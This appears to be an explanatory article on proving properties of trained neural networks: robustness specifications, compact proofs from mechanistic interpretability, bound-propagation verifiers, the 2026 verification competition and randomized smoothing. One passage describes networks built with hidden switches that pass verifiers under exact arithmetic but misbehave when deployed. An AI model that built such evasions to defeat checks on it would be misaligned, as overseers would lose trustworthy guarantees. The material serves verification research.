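# Formal guarantees about trained neural networks, and what mechanistic interpretability can add to them

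## What it means to prove something about a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and neural network verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about the fixed function. Researchers in a separate field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out which algorithm a network carries out from its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output). The two fields meet over the question of whether knowing the algorithm makes the proofs shorter or stronger.

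In a 1949 paper, Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and always returns the factorial of its input. Albarghouthi (2021) begins *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* with this proof, which was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition that the program can be checked against. People train networks for tasks such as recognising cats because nobody can write down a definition of correct behaviour. For these networks, Albarghouthi suggests proving narrower properties, such as that a small change to a photograph does not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. A formal guarantee is a proved statement of this sort, together with its assumptions and the inputs it covers.

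### Testing and proving

The ordinary way to gain confidence in a network is to test it on randomly drawn inputs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%, and ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace it to the Clopper–Pearson limit, the standard exact confidence limit for a proportion.

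That limit holds only for the distribution the engineer sampled from. Users who phrase their requests differently produce inputs from another distribution, as does an attacker searching for an input that breaks the system. Sampling can also miss rare failures within the original distribution. If a network fails on exactly one of 16.8 million equally likely inputs, 3 million random draws will miss it about 84% of the time. A proof covers every input in its stated domain, so it needs no confidence level.

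Sampling is hard to beat for average accuracy, however, because the same 3 million draws pin the average down to within about a tenth of a percentage point. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP), Gross, who works on software verification and interpretability, gave two reasons to prove an average anyway: a proof accounts for edge cases, and it is hard to fake. If a powerful automated system produces an explanation of a network, people need a way to grade the explanation that the system cannot game, and they would be able to use the length and strength of a proof built on it. Gross said that his project began as a search for proofs and turned into a way of measuring explanations.

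### Two kinds of property

Every proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the proof must establish. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a common format that pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs. The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second.

Local robustness is the property that verification researchers study most. Take a reference input x*, say a photograph, and a network f that gives one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Let y be the class it picks for x*. The network is locally robust at x* with radius ε if

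f_y(x) ≥ f_i(x) for every class i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε,

where the double bars measure the distance between two inputs. In words, no change smaller than ε moves the photograph into another class. Nothing in the definition requires y to be the right class. A network that calls a cat a cupboard, and keeps doing so under every small change, passes.

The guarantee also covers only the small region around x*. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers commonly verify the regions around a set of chosen inputs and use the results to estimate the network's overall robustness, with no guarantee for the region around any input outside the set. This is still a form of testing, although each test is a proof about a region. Global robustness is a stronger property that requires stability across the whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational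 Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classifies it as a relational specification because it compares the network's outputs on more than one input. Global robustness verifiers cannot yet handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

The other main kind of property concerns averages. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

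E[f(label, M(input))] ≥ b.

Here M is the network and f is now a scoring function that compares the network's output with the correct label. E is the average over a stated distribution of labelled inputs, and b is the bound to prove. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the network's accuracy. This is a global performance bound because it covers a whole input distribution, rather than a neighbourhood as local robustness does.

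A proof that a network is 95% accurate on average doesn't show which inputs make up the other 5%, and they might be the ones that matter. Gross replies that the proofs split the inputs into cases, bound the worst outcome in each case, and take a weighted sum of the bounds. Anyone who cares more about some cases can give them more weight without changing the proof strategy, though the resulting bound may be much worse. The formula also works with any scoring function, but somebody has to write the function down, and there is no agreed way to do so for "harm". This is a difficulty for proposals to require proofs about powerful AI systems.

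### Soundness, tightness and vacuous bounds

A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights and a specification and returns an answer, usually "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the standard definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" if it finds none is complete but not sound, because it may miss one. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls another group of methods "probably sound" because their certificates have only a small probability of being wrong.

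When the answer is a number, soundness means that the certified bound b never exceeds the true score. Sound bounds differ in tightness, which Gross and colleagues measure as the ratio of b to the true score. If a network's true accuracy is 99.9% and the proof guarantees at least 95%, the tightness is about 0.95. The loosest bounds, such as "the accuracy is at least 0%", are called vacuous because they hold for any network.

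Soundness is relative to a mathematical object that differs slightly from the network that runs on a computer. Verifiers typically assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that react to the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine, so that the exact version behaves well and the deployed version does not. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Gross and colleagues also prove their theorems over the exact real numbers. They sketch a fix, which is to bound the two rounding errors involved and subtract them from b, but leave carrying it out to future work. The correction is probably small for an ordinary network, but Szász and colleagues'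 result means that a proof about a network built by an adversary should state what arithmetic it assumes.

### What a proof costs

A proof in the style of Gross and colleagues has two parts. One is a general argument, written by people, that a computation C returns a valid lower bound for any weights it receives. The other is the record of running C on one particular network's weights. The general argument is short compared with the list of weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation needed to run C. Gross and colleagues report this length in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and by how quickly it grows as the network and its inputs get bigger.

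Proof length in this sense is the computation needed to check a proof. Gross told AXRP that it excludes the work of finding the proof, both the hours people spend studying a network and the computation used to train auxiliary models. A compact proof can therefore take a team of researchers months to find.

Two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy are always available. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. The empty proof runs nothing and concludes that the accuracy is at least 0%. A proof in between can run the network on half of the inputs and count the other half as failures. If the network gets the first half right, this proves that its accuracy is at least 50%, with half the computation. On a plot of the bound against computation, these proofs form a straight line that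 rises to the true accuracy. This line is the baseline for proofs that use no understanding of the network, and a proof above it must use some fact about how the network works.

Beating the line matters because brute force quickly becomes infeasible as sequences get longer. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only 64 tokens, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of length four, and Gross estimates that a very small network can process them all in a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional token in the sequence multiplies the number by 64. At twenty tokens there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof would take roughly 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about 2⁷⁰ (or 10²¹) times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Real vocabularies are far larger. With 50,000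 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of length four.

### Inside a transformer

Many of the networks researchers have tried to prove things about this way are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the text, and the running total is called the residual stream. At the end, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the prediction.

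Attention layers move information between positions. For each position being updated, an attention head computes a "query" vector, along with a "key" vector for each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a key is a raw attention score. The softmax function turns the raw scores x₁, x₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(xᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The head uses these weights to average the vectors at those positions, multiplies the result by two more matrices ("value" and "output"), and adds it to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers separately analyze the QK circuit, which determines how much the head attends to each position, and the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there.

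The other main component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This nonlinearity causes much of the difficulty in proving things about a network. Successive matrices alone would multiply out into a single matrix that a proof could handle in one piece, but the ReLU makes each neuron either on or off, so a layer of 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Gross told AXRP that the nonlinearities had turned out to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

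Interpretability researchers describe what these components do in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents something a person can recognise. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. A circuit is a part of the network thought to be responsible for a given behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, discusses an example from image recognition in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A neuron that detects curves early in the network feeds a later curve-detecting neuron through a small grid of weights. Most researchers would accept those weights as an explanation of the later neuron. A proof would also have to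 rule out other possibilities, such as a third neuron that detects the same curves and cancels the early detector's contribution.

Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, overwriting part of the network and measuring how its performance changes. In zero ablation, they replace the values outside the circuit with zeros, and if performance barely drops, the circuit looks sufficient. This doesn't prove that it is, because the result depends on the inputs tested and on the choice of zero as the replacement. Gross and colleagues turn the test into a proof by using pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. They set the unexplained part to whichever values hurt performance most, among those it could take on possible inputs. If the network still answers correctly, it will do so whatever the unexplained part contributes, so the proof doesn't require understanding that part.

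### Explanations as compression

ARC's post gives a small example of an explanation that shortens a proof. A logical circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, which feed two tree-shaped halves built from AND, OR and NOT gates. A final OR gate joins the halves, and the output is always TRUE. Brute force can prove this by trying all 256 input combinations. A shorter proof compares the halves. Each AND gate in one half sits opposite an OR gate in the other, and the NOT gates differ at the inputs and match everywhere else. It follows by the rules of logic that one half is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is true for any A. ARC counts 23 yes-or-no facts in this explanation. For a circuit of the same design with 64 inputs, the explanation would need 191 such facts, while brute force would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ trials.

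The hypothesis is that trained networks resemble this circuit, in that a correct account of how a network works compresses its behaviour and so should shorten a proof about it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) states that a good mechanistic understanding should let someone prove that the network performs well, and that a better understanding should make the proof shorter. The account has to compress the record of running the network on every input, but the list of weights need not shrink. Gross's example is the sparse autoencoder, which can have far more candidate features than the network has dimensions. It makes the description of the network bigger but may still shorten the proof, because only a few features are active on any one input, so each input takes less work.

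Understanding a network better does not necessarily give both a shorter proof and a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of how to judge interpretability results, treats the tightness of the bound as an explanation's accuracy and the shortness of the proof as its simplicity, and observes a trade-off between them. A simpler explanation leaves more of the network unexplained, and worst-case ablation replaces those parts with worst-case values, which loosens the bound. In a fair comparison, a better explanation should give a tighter bound at the same length, or the same bound at a shorter length.

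Gross and colleagues first tried this on transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, with partial success. Even people close to the project disagree about whether it can work for large networks. ARC regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run, because a proof must allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Gross agrees that small, patternless contributions are the biggest problem, but he told AXRP that he had not yet met anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

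## Automated verifiers and the properties they can prove today

A verifier has to prove a property for infinitely many inputs, so it cannot run the network on each one. Most verifiers instead compute a range of values that each neuron could take over a whole region of inputs, and carry these ranges forward to the output. If every output in the final range satisfies the specification, the property holds for the whole region. The method is sound as long as each range includes every value the neuron can actually take. The ranges may also include values it cannot take, and then the verifier can fail to prove a property that is true.

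### Three ways to bound a small network

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. At most one neuron is on at a time, and it outputs |x|, so y = |x| and the true range of outputs is 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any way to bound the output, because it tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is sound but twice as wide as the true one. It includes 2, which would require x to be both 1 and −1, because interval arithmetic does not record that the two neurons share an input.

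Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x by bounding the neuron with straight lines in x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1. Neither neuron can go below 0, so the method gives the true range of y, which is 0 to 1.

Splitting the region at x = 0 also works. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is off and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x. Interval arithmetic bounds y between 0 and 1 on each half, and therefore on the whole region.

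Linear relaxation is not always exact. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) equals −ReLU(x), so it never exceeds 0, but bounding each neuron with straight lines only proves that the network is at most 1/2. At x = 0, the lowest line above the first neuron has height 1/2, and any line below the second has height at most 0. Splitting the input range at x = 0 makes the bound exact, because the network equals −x on the right half and 0 on the left.

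### Linear bounds with branching

The same two ideas work for deep networks. Let z be the number that enters a neuron, and suppose it lies between l and u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off, so in both cases it behaves as a linear function. The remaining neurons are called unstable. For them the verifier uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

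To prove local robustness, the verifier needs a lower bound on the margin f_y(x) − f_i(x) between the network's chosen class y and each rival class i. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing the neurons of each layer by their lines, until it has a single linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin. The smallest value of this function, when every input number may move by up to ε from the reference input x*, is

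a·x* + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

If this bound is positive for every rival class, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier can adjust the slopes α to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point without losing soundness.

If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property with the best slopes, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The ranges are narrower in each case, so the bounds improve. The verifier drops the cases it can prove and splits the others again. It can also split the range of an input, as in the example above. Splitting on all k unstable neurons gives at most 2ᵏ cases, and the network is linear in each of them. With exact arithmetic and enough time, the search therefore settles any question of this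 kind about a ReLU network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of this type. The tool uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, tunes the slopes of those bounds by gradient ascent, and uses the on-or-off constraints from branching to tighten them. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

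CORA and PyRAT instead represent the region with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre point plus a list of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x becomes e₁, where each eᵢ is one of these numbers. A zonotope method can enclose ReLU(x) in 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4 and ReLU(−x) in 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4. Adding the two cancels the e₁ terms and leaves 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4, which lies between 0 and 1.

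Linear bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds. However, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies verifiers to the attention layers of language models, reports that CROWN's linear bounds are tighter on small models but looser on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

### What the hardness results imply

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues with the proof that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. For ReLU networks, the search for a counterexample is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. The search is therefore NP-complete, which means it is both NP-hard and in NP.

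One of the competition's benchmarks shows why verification is hard. Its networks encode logical formulas made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs other than 0 and 1, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at those two points in the allowed range. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could therefore be used to solve all such formulas quickly.

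The result is about the worst case over all ReLU networks. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 formula networks, although the largest formulas had 100 variables and so about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

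Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, a neuron that is always on and outputs z can be replaced with 5 + ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(5 − z), which also equals z but contains two neurons that are unstable whenever z can fall on either side of 5. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites networks in this way to make stable neurons unstable without changing the networks' outputs. In the benchmark that includes these rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 78% and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, solved 48%.

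The theoretical results are worse for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a particular answer. This is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, so no algorithm gets it right for every encoder. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, as on real computers, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas for NP-hard problems this is only conjectured.

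*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed by verifiers that can query a language model but not read its weights. In the worst case, proving a property of all texts up to a given length takes a number of queries proportional to the number of such texts. The bound does not apply to verifiers that read the weights. The paper recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as the texts that match a fixed pattern.

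### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers, held since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores zero if it answers "unknown" or runs out of time. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost and scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

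*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first among the seven ranked tools. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its regular track. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 points out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

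α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting anything, and it proved 544 properties. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the designers of several benchmarks had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

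The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Numbers in each input | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft controllers | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
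| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, and the properties cover ranges of its five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. When researchers first verified these properties, the computations took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the properties.

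ResNets are image classifiers with connections that skip layers. The two in the CIFAR-100 benchmark sort small photographs into 100 classes, and each instance covers a region around one photograph. The designers removed the photographs that plain CROWN could verify and kept a small share with known counterexamples. The 80% is therefore a score on the harder photographs and would probably be higher on an unfiltered sample.

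The filtering was stricter for the vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. The designers removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images for which a long search had found a counterexample. The 61.5% is the share of the remaining images that α,β-CROWN verified within 100 seconds each. The models are also much simplified, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In each instance the colour values may change by at most ε = 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

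Another tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, classified all 200 vision transformer properties as true, taking about a second for each. This may not be a breakthrough, because Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark has hardly any instances with counterexamples and so may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also lost points on ten instances from other benchmarks for answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample.

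The traffic sign networks have a different weakness. Most of their weights and activations are either +1 or −1, so small changes can make a neuron jump from one value to the other. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remain unresolved.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property. This is largely because of the input regions, some of which let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input numbers change. When only one pixel can change, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region, so the network is close to linear there and the verifier has few neurons to split into cases. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took under 30 seconds, and the other three took more than 1,000 seconds each.

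The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all 32 of its instances. Dividing each of two inputs into ten parts gives 100 small regions, which a verifier can check one by one, but dividing each of the 3,072 numbers in an image the same way would give 10³⁰⁷² regions.

Small networks can also be hard for some tools. The competition included a model of a drone and its controller with just 275 parameters. The task was to prove that the controller keeps the drone stable. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties. PyRAT proved none, although it proved 15 of the 18 for VGG-16. Some of the gap may be due to tools not supporting this type of specification.

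Training also has a large effect on what a verifier can prove. Ordinary training lowers the error on the training examples. Adversarial training searches the region around each example for an input with a high error and trains on that input. Certified training computes a proved upper bound on the error over the whole region, often with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. This pushes the network towards weights for which bounds that take little compute are tight.

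Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested six image classifiers trained with a method that combines adversarial and interval-based training. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He measured each network's certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

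For photographs in ten classes and ε = 2/255, the smaller network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for the larger radius therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images at the smaller radius but only 1.3% at the larger one. Larger regions should be harder to verify, so training for the larger radius probably produced a network that was easier to bound.

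A wider version of the network at ε = 2/255 had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. It may still be more robust than the narrower network, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. If all of those images are correctly classified and robust, its true robust accuracy is 74.6%, while the narrower network's is at most 72.6%.

α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 cases across all six networks. The competition's benchmark consists of 60 of these cases, chosen to include many slow ones, so α,β-CROWN's score of 63% there understates its general performance on such networks.

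### Rounding errors and unchecked proofs

The gap between exact and rounded arithmetic that Szász and colleagues exploited also affects the competition. A verifier can account for its own rounding by always rounding bounds in the safe direction. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on ordinary processors.

Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Until 2025 the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a fixed tolerance. One tool could therefore prove that a property held while another produced an input that violated only the relaxed version of that property, and both answers could count as correct.

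In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance for inputs, so a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the stated region. They then run the network on the counterexample with reference software, a fixed version of a standard package. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that declared the property true loses points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools lose none. This would happen, for example, if the property is that an output never exceeds 0.5 and the reference software returns 0.49995. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds and another program might judge a borderline case differently.

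Proofs get much less scrutiny than counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network once, but they accept a claim that a property is true unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox received credit for 204 of them in the regular track, so a "verified" entry in the results is not always a formal guarantee.

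The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark to catch unsound tools, with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN itself solved 59 of the 60 instances and received a penalty on the other, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. A more thorough remedy would be to make each tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal. For branch and bound, such a proof would list the splits and a bound for every final case, so its length would grow with the number of cases.

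### Small regions and little understanding

A proof about the region around a single image covers far more inputs than testing could. If each of the image's 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, and even a second photograph of the same object usually falls outside the region. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and takes a vote over the network's answers, can handle larger networks, but its guarantees are also local and hold only with high probability.

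Some benchmarks go beyond small regions. One contains safety properties that must hold over the entire range of states of simple control systems. Three tools solved all 12 instances, though these systems have only two to six state variables. The specification format introduced in 2026 also allows properties that compare several inputs or several networks, such as global robustness.

Verifiers are still far from handling language models, as the competition's main text benchmark shows. In it, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons uses 30 numbers to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier examines boxes of possible inputs to the classifier, each containing several rewordings of the same sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to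 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that supplies the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence.

These tools treat a network's weights as a list of numbers and use no information about the algorithm it has learned, so the same procedure applies to a random network. This can make proofs much longer than necessary. For example, a verifier might have to prove that the sum of 50 copies of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ), each with its own input between −1 and 1, never exceeds 0. Linear relaxation overestimates a copy's maximum by 1/2 whenever the sign of its input is undecided, so a verifier that relies on splitting alone has to fix all 50 signs in every case, which makes 2⁵⁰ cases, about 10¹⁵. Somebody who notices that each copy is just −ReLU(xᵢ) can finish the proof with 50 short checks. The cutting planes in α,β-CROWN might be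 enough to exploit a pattern this simple, but the tool would have to find it without any description of what the network computes.

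## Smoothing and generalization bounds, which hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing and generalization bounds work on networks too large for most verifiers, because neither has to bound every neuron. Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and proves that the most common answer is stable. Generalization bounds limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, based on how few bits it takes to describe the network. Both rely on random samples, so a guarantee can be wrong, but only with a small probability that the user sets in advance.

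### Voting over noisy copies

Take any classifier f and an input x. Add an independent random number to each number in x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and run f on the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far x can move before g might change its answer. If f returns some class with probability p > 1/2 on the noisy copies of x, then g returns that class for every input closer to x than

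R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 steps of the usual colour scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

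The proof is based on the worst possible f. When an attacker shifts x, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. We know only that f gave the chosen class on 90% of the old cloud. The worst f gives other classes on the remaining 10%, and that 10% lies where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this f, a shift of length d lowers the probability of the chosen class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This falls to one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other f with the same p, the chosen class is at least as probable after the same shift.

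The argument works for an f of any size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone, so a better guarantee would need more information about the network.

### What the certificate covers

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is only about 0.99993, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results consistent with this cap. With σ = 0.25, which puts the cap at about 0.95, several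 smoothing methods certify between 69% and 97% of handwritten digits at radius 0.75, and none at radius 1. Increasing σ raises the cap but also hides more of the image.

Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on noisy photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and then smoothed it. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified to radius 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it labelled 57% correctly, and 37% were both correct and certified to radius 1. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% were both correct and certified to radius 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds, so they certified only 500 images. The radius around each image is proved with high confidence, but the 49% is an estimate from those 500 images, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

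Those figures date from 2019, and later researchers start from stronger classifiers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows a method by Carlini and colleagues in which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy before an existing classifier labels it. The paper's classifier correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs without added noise. The more accurately it labels the cleaned copies, the higher p is and the larger the certified radius.

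The guarantee covers g, the whole procedure of adding noise and voting. The original network f may still change its answer under a tiny change to the image, so the certificate doesn't apply if f is deployed alone. Running g requires running f many times per input. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of ImageNet images, and with 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's true answer, but can push the vote so close to a tie that the sampled version abstains.

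### Turning a short description into a bound

A generalization bound covers a network's average error, so it is closer to a global performance bound than to local robustness. If an engineer fixes a network and then draws n random examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the network's true error exceeding its error on those examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This bound doesn't hold for training examples, because training uses them to choose the network.

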